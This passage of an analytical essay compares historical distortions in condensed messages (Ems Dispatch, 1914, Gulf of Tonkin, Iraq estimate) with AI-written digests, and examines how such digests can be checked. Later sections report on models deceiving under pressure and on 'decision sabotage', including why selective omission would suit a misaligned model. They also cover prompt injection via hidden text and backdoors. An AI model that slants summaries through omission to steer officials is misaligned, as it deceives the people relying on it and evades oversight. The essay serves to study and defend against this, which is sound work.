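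The published version goes straight from the demand to the king's refusal to see the ambassador. Like the original, it ends with the king having nothing further to say, but it leaves out the news that came just before, which Benedetti had been waiting for. Without that news, the king's words are the whole reply and read as a snub.

Bismarck later wrote that the effect came from the form, which made the announcement appear decisive, and not from "stronger words". His edits support this, since he cut some of the harshest words in the telegram. Abeken had quoted the king as saying that Benedetti "intercepted" him, that the demand was most insistent, and that his last answer was "somewhat severe".

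Bismarck falsified Abeken's telegram as well as cutting it, contrary to the popular claim that he only cut. He added an opening clause stating that Spain had already officially informed France of the withdrawal, which makes Benedetti's demand look more unreasonable. He also changed the king's decision "not to receive" the ambassador into a refusal to receive him. A claim-by-claim check would catch the added clause and perhaps the changed verb, but it would miss the final words, which caused most of the harm.

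The newspaper text offended both countries. Germans thought France had made an unacceptable demand. According to *Ems Dispatch, Bismarck's Edited Version*, the French concluded that Wilhelm had rudely rejected a sincere attempt to settle the dispute. France declared war on 19 July, and the other German states sided with Prussia.

A note on the facsimile of Abeken's telegram describes the shortened version as giving the French foreign minister a casus belli, a justification for war, which is different from making him want one. Historians still argue over how much to blame Bismarck, who wanted a war, and how much to blame the French government, which had won its main point and then asked for more. Bismarck's edit clearly affected how the war began. Because France looked like the aggressor, the south German states found it easier to fight alongside Prussia, and a few months later they joined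 the new German Empire.

### British proposals to Vienna, July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, tried several times to arrange mediation. Some of his proposals reached Austria-Hungary through its ally, Germany.

On 27 July, the German ambassador in London reported that Grey wanted Germany to use its influence in Vienna to save the peace. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, forwarded the proposal and asked what Count Berchtold, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, thought of it. Bethmann's critics say he left out the end of the ambassador's telegram, which described a general belief in London that the outcome depended on Berlin, and that Berlin could restrain Vienna if it seriously wanted peace.

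This cut left Grey's proposal intact, but Berchtold didn't learn that other governments would hold Germany responsible. Knowing this might have made him less sure of German support. He did have his own ambassador in London, who could report the mood there.

A comment made separately from the text may have done more harm than the cut, because even a complete copy of Grey's words would have arrived with advice to ignore them. The Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had warned him that British proposals were coming and that Germany in no way identified with them. Berchtold seems to have applied this warning to the proposal of 27 July, although Bethmann had submitted that proposal for his consideration.

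Bethmann also shortened a message from his emperor. Kaiser Wilhelm II read Serbia's conciliatory reply to the ultimatum and decided it removed any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then stop. Bethmann passed on the plan but left out the Kaiser's opinion that there was no longer a reason to fight. He also told the German ambassador in Vienna not to restrain the Austrians.

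This was the more serious omission, because Berchtold was counting on German help if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia before the message left Berlin, so a full version couldn't have prevented the declaration, but it could have given Vienna a reason to halt its army.

Historians disagree about what Bethmann wanted. Fritz Fischer and others argued that Germany provoked the war deliberately, while Gerhard Ritter and his followers thought it was defending a weakening ally. Jarausch (2012) takes a position between them in *The Illusion of Limited War*, an essay first published in 1969. He argues that Bethmann took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war against Serbia while accepting that it might grow into a war with Russia and France. If Jarausch is right, the omissions served a policy Bethmann had already chosen, and they are better evidence of what he intended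 than of why the war happened.

### Intercepts from the Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese naval bases, and Congress passed a resolution that let him use force in Southeast Asia largely as he saw fit.

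The second attack never happened. Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reconstructed that night from the agency's files in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*. He found that the North Vietnamese navy had lost track of the American ships and was busy salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August.

Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports from 3 to 6 August that were relevant to the supposed attack. An NSA chronology from October 1964 used only the six that could suggest an aggressive plan. The other 53 included reports on the salvage work and instructions to North Vietnamese boats to stay away from the Americans. Like the digest of four alarming bases in the earlier example, the chronology left out the evidence that would have changed the reader's mind.

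Hanyok writes that nearly 90% of the relevant intelligence was missing from this chronology and the summaries the NSA produced after the event. The figure doesn't measure how much of the evidence Johnson saw before he ordered the strikes, though people sometimes read it that way. The omissions persisted when Senate committees investigated in 1968 and 1975, because the NSA gave them material from the chronology.

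The NSA's reports also changed the meaning of individual intercepts.

| What the intercept or first translation contained | What American readers received |
|---|---|
| Boats were to get ready for operations, with no target named | An operation was planned against the US patrol |
| "We sacrificed two comrades" | "We sacrificed two ships" |
| An order for "when you meet the enemy" | A boat commander "had met the enemy" |
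| A merchant ship reported two propeller planes coming to investigate a ship | Two presumably North Vietnamese aircraft had apparently shadowed the destroyers |

The third row closely resembles the hardened digest in the naval example. An instruction for a possible future fight became a report that a fight had taken place. In the first row, an interpretation was presented as fact. A US Marine station at Phu Bai in South Vietnam sent the warning, and the *Maddox*'s on-site commander, Captain John Herrick, didn't know that the intercept had named no target. A US Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines thought the same intercept was about refuelling.

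The change from "comrades" to "ships" had the most influence. It appeared in an NSA translation that looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle. The NSA had probably joined two separate messages, one about losses on 2 August and one about flares and gunfire the North Vietnamese had seen from a distance on 4 August. The sender had logged the first message while the American destroyers were still firing, too early for it to be a report on a finished battle. The translation left out that time, so officials in Washington couldn't notice the problem.

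Johnson had approved a strike by 2 p.m. Washington time on 4 August, about half an hour before the translation came out. Herrick had already reported that the action left "many doubts", and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted confirmation before any planes took off. Late that afternoon, McNamara and the military chiefs agreed on five pieces of evidence for an attack. Three of the five depended at least partly on the same faulty translation. Two came from it, and the third was the opinion of Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the US commander in the Pacific, whom it had helped to convince.

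### The dispute within the NSA

Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the NSA had misled anyone. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), he argued that the CIA, the military chiefs and others had received all the intercept reports and that the chronology was only an internal history. He also pointed out that Johnson knew the meaning of "comrades" was uncertain. Johnson recalled in his memoirs that experts had told him the phrase could mean two boats or two men.

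In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, Hanyok (2006) replied that the Vietnamese word for "comrade" can't reasonably mean "boat". The experts could have settled the question by looking at the original text, but Johnson doesn't mention that anyone did. Hanyok does not directly answer the claim that other agencies had received all the reports. Both men could be partly right. An official with time to assemble the reports may have had dozens available, while everyone else read simpler and more alarming summaries.

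Giles also argued that the air strikes rested mainly on eyewitness accounts. He quoted McNamara as telling a Senate hearing in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor". Hanyok checked the transcript and found that a senator had said those words in a friendly question, and that McNamara had briefly agreed. The correction weakens Giles's argument less than it might seem to, because McNamara had just said that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. But by 1968 McNamara was defending his decision, and on the day of the decision Sharp had said that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far".

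Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes of 5 August happening without the intercepts. The intercepts' effect on the wider war is less certain, and some historians think the false report may not have mattered at all. Johnson's officials had drafted a resolution on the use of force two months before the incident. Johnson didn't retaliate when two other destroyers reported a similar encounter in September, although he had the resolution by then. He began sustained bombing only after a real attack on an American base in February 1965. The faulty translation probably helped cause one raid and get the resolution through Congress that August, but it doesn't explain the war that followed.

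### The estimate on Iraq, October 2002

Hanyok finished his study in 2001, but the public didn't see it until 2005. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, cites a *New York Times* report that NSA officials feared "uncomfortable comparisons" with the intelligence used to justify the Iraq war.

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter white paper. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two in its 2004 report. One key judgment in the estimate began, "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs." The white paper left out "We judge that", which presented an opinion as a fact. Models often drop the same kind of phrase from medical notes.

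The white paper also did not name the agencies that disagreed. In the estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The white paper said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but not that these included specialists at the Energy Department, which had much of the government's expertise on enrichment. It did not mention an Air Force dissent about the purpose of Iraq's drones.

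The white paper was for the public. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before voting to authorize force about a week later, but reportedly few did. President George W. Bush received a one-page summary, and press accounts conflict on whether it mentioned the dissents.

The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also found that most of the key judgments in the full estimate were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. A faithful summary would have sounded less certain but still been wrong about Iraq's weapons.

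The shortening probably affected Congress and the public more than the White House. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August, before the estimate existed, that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A few more caveats in October probably would not have changed the administration's policy, but they could have made the vote in Congress harder to win.

### Human editors and models

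The people who shortened these messages dropped hedges, conditions and dissents, as models do. People can also do better than models. The medical specialists' summaries exaggerated far less than the models' did, but those specialists had time and little reason to slant their summaries. The NSA's crisis team worked shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of its linguists had left language school only a year or two earlier.

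Bismarck and Bethmann shortened texts to serve their policies. The motives at the NSA are less clear. Hanyok thinks its staff deliberately selected evidence to support the Navy's account, but he found no order to do so and no sign that the White House forced them. He believes they were convinced the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it. One linguist recalled that the analysts were unsure which battle the crucial message described and that the final choice amounted to a "coin toss".

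A model can make the same omission without a political motive, but that doesn't make the error easier to correct. A French minister who knew that Bismarck wanted a quarrel had a reason to ask for the full account, whereas a reader who assumes that a model has no stake in the matter may not think to ask for it.

Human editors can also answer questions about their choices. On 6 August 1964, a Defense Intelligence Agency official told the NSA that McNamara found its latest summary insufficient. The NSA searched its files, found no intercepts from just before the supposed attack, and asked its field stations, which had none either. The weakness of the case was clear within hours of the question, but American planes had bombed North Vietnam the day before.

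A model answers follow-up questions much faster than an analyst, and it can search the source text again. Its explanation of why it left something out is less useful, because that explanation is new text that may have little to do with how the model produced the summary. An analyst's explanation can also be wrong or dishonest, but an investigator can check it against drafts, messages and colleagues' memories, as Hanyok did.

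The biggest difference with AI is that many stations can share one model's errors. In 1964, two stations read the same intercept, and one took it to describe an attack while the other took it to describe refuelling. Anyone who had both reports could tell that the meaning was in doubt. If each station misreads one message in ten and their errors are independent, both will misread the same message only once in a hundred. If both use the same model, they could make the same mistake on one message in ten.

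Bismarck edited a single telegram, but a model that tends to drop "We judge that" may do so for the analyst, the minister, the opposition and an allied government on the same morning. The errors in their summaries wouldn't match exactly, because their prompts and documents would differ. Still, a government that asks its allies for a second opinion could get one based on the same model's summary.

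The same uniformity makes a model's omissions easier to measure and correct. An agency can give its model the same message a hundred times, with the condition at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and count how often the summary leaves it out. Nobody can run a similar test on the analysts of 1964 to see how they would have translated the intercept without the pressure of that afternoon. If a new instruction to the model fixes the problem, every office that uses the model can have the correction the same day.

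## Could a model or an adversary slant a digest on purpose?

A model or an adversary could slant a digest on purpose, though there is no known public case of either in a digest that a leader relied on. An adversary can write a text so that a model summarizes it the way the adversary wants. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could slant a digest through what it leaves out. But a slanted digest isn't proof of either, because ordinary training can also give a model a bias that nobody intended.

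The wording of a digest can't show whether a model slanted it on purpose. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that wrongly tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement helps with anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may agree with what the user seems to believe, because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an aim that the false claim serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call it strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the reader as a way to advance it, and selects its output for that reason.

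### Tilts that nobody intended

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for models that treat matching subjects from the political left and right differently without stating an opinion. For example, "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims" contains the same facts as "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well", but the second is more favorable to the speaker. Either sentence is defensible, so you can detect a bias only if a model keeps choosing the more favorable order for one side.

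They list 38 such techniques in seven categories: information selection, framing and emphasis, linguistic manipulation, agency and causality, sourcing and authority, rhetorical deflection, and epistemic double standards (demanding more proof from one side). The list is about domestic politics, but many of them would also work in a digest of the invented naval message.

| Technique | What it means | Invented example |
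|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Presenting only the facts that support one account | The digest reports the threat to fire and leaves out the envoy |
| Uneven hedging | Qualifying inconvenient facts and stating convenient ones flatly | "They will fire on ships that enter the zone. They appear to be offering talks." |
| Loaded verbs | One side "states" things and the other "claims" them | "They claim that they do not seek war." |
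| Undercutting | Using "but" to play down whatever comes before it | "They offer talks on Thursday, but they will fire on ships that enter the zone." |

Cherry-picking probably matters most with a strong model. In the experiment with medical exam questions, the strongest models' wording made little difference once the facts were fixed.

To measure the bias, Phan and colleagues compiled 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to argue for and against both subjects in a pair, using 20 differently worded requests, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model. GPT-5.5 compared the two answers in each pair and graded the difference in treatment as none, slight or frequent. A model's sentiment consistency is its average grade, and 100% would mean GPT-5.5 found no bias in any pair.

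A model could score well on this measure by giving equally evasive answers about everyone, so Phan and colleagues added a second score, helpfulness consistency, which measures whether the answers fulfilled the request.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
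| Qwen3-14B before training | 21% | 52% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 62% | 95% |

The last row shows the effect of their remedy. For each training topic, a model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning text. The researchers then rewarded Qwen3-14B, a small open model, for answers that fell midway between the two and were still useful. About 1,000 training prompts were enough for it to outscore every larger model in the comparison. Its score on a separate test of even-handedness, designed by other researchers, also rose from 82% to 98%.

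Instructing the model worked less well than training it. Adding Anthropic's even-handedness prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment consistency from 39% to 51% but lowered its helpfulness consistency from 64% to 52%. The answers became more balanced partly because they contained less information. Similarly, a digest could be balanced by being equally vague about both sides' threats, but it wouldn't be useful.

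GPT-5.5 graded its own answers along with the others, although the ranking of the models stayed the same when other models did the grading. A more basic objection is that a difference in treatment isn't always a bias. The pairs include systemic racism and rugged individualism, and honest accounts of such different things should differ. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the training target has a similar weakness. If the two texts that mark the ends of the scale are lopsided, the midpoint will be too. In a crisis, the midpoint between a hostile and a friendly reading of a message may also be wrong.

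The study shows that models have consistent tilts, but it didn't test whether their digests do, because none of the requests asked for a summary. A test of digests would avoid the objection about unequal pairs by keeping the message identical and changing only the name of the country that sent it. If the model keeps "We do not seek war" in 90 of 100 digests when the sender is an ally and in 60 of 100 when it is a rival, the difference comes from the name. Such a tilt could still have a reasonable cause, since a rival's assurances may deserve less trust, but the official should make that judgment and can't do so if the digest leaves the sentence out.

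### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested whether models tend towards conflict by having them govern countries in simulated crises. These studies measure which actions a model chooses, not how it summarizes a message, so they are only indirect evidence about digests.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. All five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now long out of date.

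The study used a digest, although it didn't set out to test it. After each day, GPT-3.5 summarized the consequences of everyone's actions, and the players read its summary before they chose again. An unfaithful summary could therefore have caused some of the escalation. Four of the models also saw a list of past actions. GPT-4-Base, which couldn't take in as much text, saw only the summaries, and it escalated the most. The summaries may have contributed to this, but the more likely explanation is that GPT-4-Base lacked the training that makes models less harmful. Rivera and colleagues report that varying the prompts did not significantly change their results.

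In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of this game with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 with the original settings to 3.33 when they made the model's word choices almost completely predictable, and to 2.76 when they instead told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

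I think this goes too far, given that the evidence is ten runs per setting of one small model, in a game that didn't score whether the countries achieved their aims. The result does show that a few words of instruction can strongly change what a model does, for better or worse. A prompt that is sensible for a model that proposes actions could be harmful for one that writes digests, because a summarizer told to favour de-escalation might leave out a real threat.

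In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crises. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. None of the models chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

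GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But the result suggests that if an agency passes the deadline digest to a second model and asks for options, the invented 48-hour limit could make the options more violent.

The press coverage of Payne's study is an example of sharpening. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by saying that the models "launched nuclear strikes" in 95% of the scenarios, misreporting signals as attacks. The article corrects this two sentences later, but then attributes Gemini's 79% to GPT-5.2. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to mislead, but a reader who saw only the first sentence would badly misunderstand the study.

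### Do models mislead people to serve an aim?

Models do deceive when their situation gives them a reason. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine leading models on 1,532 tasks from professional settings, comparing neutral versions with versions that added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions increased deception across the models, even those that rarely deceived in the neutral versions. Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when testers told it to pursue one narrow objective, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept its word while the stakes were low, but once it escalated further, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

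In each case, the test gave the model a reason to deceive. A misaligned model would need an aim of its own that persists from one task to the next, and these results don't show one. They are still relevant to a crisis, which involves a lot of pressure and conflict.

The tests also provide little evidence about selective digests. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests) for misleading output and found that all of them test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission. Three partly cover true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis, but none focuses on them. A model could therefore do well on most deception tests and still write misleading digests. The survey dates from April 2026, so newer tests may have begun to address this.

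Developers have considered the more general danger for some time. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations*, an early set of tests on older Claude models, examined, among other things, whether a model could steer people towards bad decisions without appearing suspicious. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that describes something very close to a deliberately slanted digest. In what the report calls "decision sabotage", a model that shapes the information reaching important officials uses its position to influence government actions for its own ends. Anthropic believes that governments account for most of the sabotage risk that remains outside AI companies. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and lists decision sabotage among its eight routes to catastrophe.

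### Why summarizing would suit a misaligned model

A summary has to leave things out, so every omission has an innocent explanation. A reader who checks the source text can see that a digest has invented a 48-hour deadline, but will probably assume that a missing mention of the envoy was left out to save space. Shi and colleagues suggest that strategically deceptive systems may tend to produce statements that are true but misleading, because these are the hardest to detect and penalize. This is a prediction, and nobody has shown a model doing it in a government's digests.

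The strongest reply is that one slanted digest rarely has much effect, so the model would have to slant many digests in the same direction. The small daily tilt in the earlier example raised an estimate from 10% to 66% in 30 days. If the tilt had been towards alarm on 18 of those days and towards calm on the other 12, the estimate would have ended at only 16%.

Anthropic relies mainly on this reply. It found no coherent hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6 and considers that "largely sufficient" to rule out the risk, because decision sabotage would require frequent actions in many settings. But for government settings, it cites only "a few very lightweight assessments". Acting consistently may also be easier for a model than for a human conspirator, because every copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers that training produces). If training had left the model with a lasting aim, thousands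 of copies could slant digests the same way without communicating.

The knowledge needed to slant a digest precisely is harder to get. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor knows exactly how sure the judge must be to convict. A model that condenses one cable usually doesn't know who will read the digest, what that person already believes or what would make them act. It could still push the reader crudely towards alarm or calm, and the example of the ten bases shows that crude selection can be enough. Steering a leader to a particular decision would take much more information, although an AI assistant that keeps a record of an official's questions might have it.

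The omission also fails if the official learns about the envoy through another channel, such as a phone call from the ambassador. But the official would probably put it down to ordinary carelessness and go on using the digests, so one discovered omission would do little to stop the model from slanting later ones.

Anthropic's other main reply is that governments adopt new technology cautiously and would give its models a limited role. This argument was more convincing in February than it is now, given the spread of GenAI.mil and the CIA's plans for AI co-workers. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence describes governments as "effectively automating parts of the job within the intel apparatus". His examples concern surveillance, not briefings for leaders. Still, Anthropic says in its report that evidence of governments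 relying heavily on a language model for high-stakes decisions would cast doubt on the report's conclusions. It also rates monitoring as a weak protection because it can see little of what its models do inside governments.

Anthropic has since raised its rating of overall misalignment risk, from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes hacking as the biggest reason for changes in the new report, but hacking is weak evidence of whether a model would slant a summary. The explainer *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* shows that Anthropic's list still includes undermining government decisions.

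### Text written for the machine

An outsider can slant a digest even if the model has no bias or aim of its own. A language model receives its instructions and the source text together, so a sentence in the source text can act as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

People have tried to slant AI reviews of scientific papers. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 draft papers, some of which told AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. The instructions were in white text or tiny print that a human reader would miss. This shows that people will write for an AI when they expect one to read their work, but it doesn't show how often this works.

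A government is unlikely to try the same thing in a formal letter to another head of state. The recipient's officials would handle the file, and if they found the instruction, they would know the sender had meant to deceive them. Open sources are more exposed, because anyone can publish material that a tool like Osiris will condense. A third country that wanted two rivals to distrust each other could also plant text there.

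A sender can slant a digest without hidden instructions. Earlier sections described evidence that summaries represent confident opinions better than hesitant ones, and that models may overlook material in the middle of a long input. A sender who knows this can state favorable points confidently and put unfavorable ones in the middle. A filter wouldn't help, because the text contains nothing improper to remove.

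An honest sender can use the same knowledge. A government that issues a deterrent threat needs the other side to see the condition attached to it, so it would be wise to repeat that condition and keep it close to the threat.

A sender can slant a digest by shaping the message only if a model will summarize it, the sender can roughly predict how, and the reader won't check the original. Anyone can practise on commercial models, which makes the summary easier to predict. An agency's own prompt and settings would make it less predictable, unless an intruder had seen them.

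An adversary could instead tamper with the model by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. This requires access to the training data or the model itself, which is much harder than getting someone to read a press release. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind on its models and thinks one is unlikely. It also admits that it might miss a backdoor aimed at governments, because it can't test its models in realistic enough government conditions. The risk is simpler for an agency that uses a model from a developer in a rival country, because the developer already has the access needed to tamper with it.

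An official who discovers a slanted digest may be too quick to blame the adversary. Suppose that 1% of an adversary's messages contain text meant to manipulate the model, that this text makes the model drop a particular warning 90% of the time, and that the model drops the same warning from half of all ordinary messages. If the warning is missing, the chance that the message contained such text rises from 1% to only 1.8%. A hidden instruction in the file would be far stronger evidence, because an honest sender has no reason to put one there. In a crisis, an official who mistakes a model's ordinary omission for manipulation has one more false reason to expect an attack.

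## How can a faulty or slanted digest be caught?

Catching a bad digest requires comparing it with the source text, and the comparison works the same way whether a model slanted the digest by accident or an adversary caused the slant. There are several methods of comparison, and each misses some errors. For example, a check that catches an invented deadline can miss the omission of an offer of talks.

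The four digests of the naval message each distort it differently. The truncated one omits the envoy and the denial of war, the hardened one drops the "if" and the "may", the soothing one reduces the threats to "concern", and the deadline one adds a 48-hour limit. The table gives the results of applying five checks to these digests by hand, so it shows what each check can detect in principle, not how often it works in practice.

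| Check | Truncated | Hardened | Soothing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for each sentence | Passes | Fails if the checker is strict | May pass | Fails |
| Coverage of the source | Fails | Passes unless the checker looks for conditions | Fails | Passes |
| Table of hedges and conditions | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Quotation of key sentences | Exposed if the quotes include the offer | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed only to an attentive reader |
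| Tally of threats and reassurances | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |

### Checking what is there

In a support check, software links each sentence in the digest to the source sentence behind it, and a person or a program decides whether the source supports the digest. The digest's mention of 48 hours fails immediately because no source sentence matches it. "They will fire on our ships" also fails if the checker is strict, because the source makes the threat conditional, beginning with "If your ships enter the closed zone".

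The links help only if a reader follows them, because AI assistants often cited news pages that didn't contain the claim, and automatic detectors do worst on subtle errors. Following a link also shows the reader the sentences around the cited passage. These would include the offer to send an envoy in a five-sentence message, but probably not in 300 pages of cables.

### Checking what is missing

In a coverage check, someone goes through the source and looks for each important point in the digest. This takes about a minute for a five-sentence source. A long source requires a list of what matters, which an agency can write before a crisis. For an adversary's message, the list might include threats, conditions, deadlines, demands, offers, ways to get in touch and statements about what the sender wants. For a batch of reports, it should also include any report that contradicts the others and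 any expected event that didn't happen.

The list should ask for the condition of each threat as well as the threat itself, or the hardened digest will pass.

A list also covers only what its writers expected. Suppose the adversary mentions in passing that it has released a captured pilot. That may be the friendliest sentence in the letter, but a list of threats, demands and offers would miss it. Adding "anything the sender has never said before" to the list could help, but only if the checker knows the earlier messages.

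### Hedges, conditions and exact words

A side-by-side table shows what happened to each hedge and condition.

| Wording in the message | Hardened digest | Deadline digest |
|---|---|---|
| "If your ships enter the closed zone" | Missing | "ships that enter it" |
| "We may have to consider" | "are considering" | "They may have to consider" |

A program that only searches for the word "if" would wrongly flag the deadline digest, which keeps the condition but words it differently. It would also miss a condition such as "Stay out of the zone and nobody will be hurt". A person who compares the two wordings side by side can settle most of these cases in seconds.

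A digest can avoid the problem of rewording by quoting the sentences that threaten, promise, demand or offer something. The model shouldn't write the quotations itself, because models sometimes alter or invent them. It can pick the sentences by number, and an ordinary program can copy them from the source. The choice of sentences can still mislead, as it did in the summary about deaths on Mount Everest. A quotation also won't remove a false claim elsewhere in the digest. A reader of the deadline digest would still have to notice that the quoted threat contains no time limit.

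All these checks assume that the source text is right. If the adversary writes in another language, the checker usually compares the digest with a translation. No check against the English text would have caught the change from "comrades" to "ships" in 1964. A digest should print the original words next to the translation of each operative sentence, so that a linguist can check the translation.

### Counting reports and swapping names

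A tally gives the number of reports on each side. In the example of the ten bases, "four alarming, six reassuring" led to the same threat estimate as reading everything. The total number of reports should come from the system that stores them, not from the model. If the system received twelve reports and the tally adds up to ten, two are missing. But a tally works only if the reports are independent and about equally strong, and if the model sorts them correctly. Quiet signals of restraint are the hardest to sort.

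A swap test exchanges two countries' names in a message to check whether the model then summarizes the message differently. The test needs many digests to give a clear result. If the digests keep a reassurance 80% of the time for one sender and 70% for the other, the difference could easily be chance with 100 digests of each version. About 300 of each, which a model can write overnight, would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

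The tester has to swap the leaders, capitals and ships too, or the model can still recognize the countries. But a complete swap can make the message implausible, for example by having a landlocked country threaten to close a strait. The model may then treat the message differently for that reason, not because of a bias. Adding a version with two invented countries would help separate the two explanations.

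The table omits the swap test because it can't catch any of the four digests. The test measures how a model behaves across many texts. A model that drops the "if" from every country's threats passes because it treats all the countries the same way.

### Can a second model check the first?

A second model can run most of these checks in seconds, but it may miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

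Some of this agreement arises because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and would attract people too. But in one case, a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. An agency that buys its checker from a different vendor may therefore get less independence than it expects.

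The same study tested models as judges. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured shared errors in forecasts, which are closer to a threat estimate. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by

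$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

Asking three models with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 32%.

Neither study tested summaries, and omissions may be harder to catch. If two models misread a threat in different ways, their summaries will contradict each other and give the reader a reason to open the source, but there will be no contradiction if both leave out the envoy. Running one model several times has the same weakness, since what a model prioritizes hardly changes from one run to the next.

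Asking the checking model a specific question may help more than using a model from a different vendor. Models recognized the strength of a hedge far more often when asked about it than they preserved it in a summary. A checker that answers "Under what condition will they fire?" from the source and again from the digest might therefore catch an "if" that the same model dropped when summarizing. Nobody appears to have tested this on diplomatic messages. A hidden instruction in the source could also affect the checker, which reads the same text.

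### What a human reviewer can see

A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs eight minutes for a 2,000-word report and less than half a minute for its 100-word digest. Comparing 20 digests with their sources takes about two hours and 50 minutes. Reading only the digests takes eight minutes, so a busy office will be tempted to review them without checking the sources.

A reviewer with only the digest can't find an omission, however careful they are. The truncated digest would be a faithful summary of a message that ended after its third sentence, and nothing in the digest shows whether that message or the longer one arrived. The reviewer might notice a contradiction with yesterday's cable or a threat that seems out of character, but only because they know something that isn't in the digest.

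Reviewing a random sample takes less time. Comparing two of each day's 20 digests with their sources takes about 17 minutes. A single bad digest has only a 10% chance of being in that day's sample, so sampling gives the leader little protection on any given morning. It is more useful for estimating how often the model's digests have serious faults. If 100 days of sampling, or 200 comparisons, reveal no serious fault, the true rate on days like those is probably below 1.5%, though the rate in a crisis could be much higher.

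It is safer to read the source first and write down its main points before opening the digest. A reviewer who starts with the digest already has an idea of what the message is about and may skim the source to confirm it.

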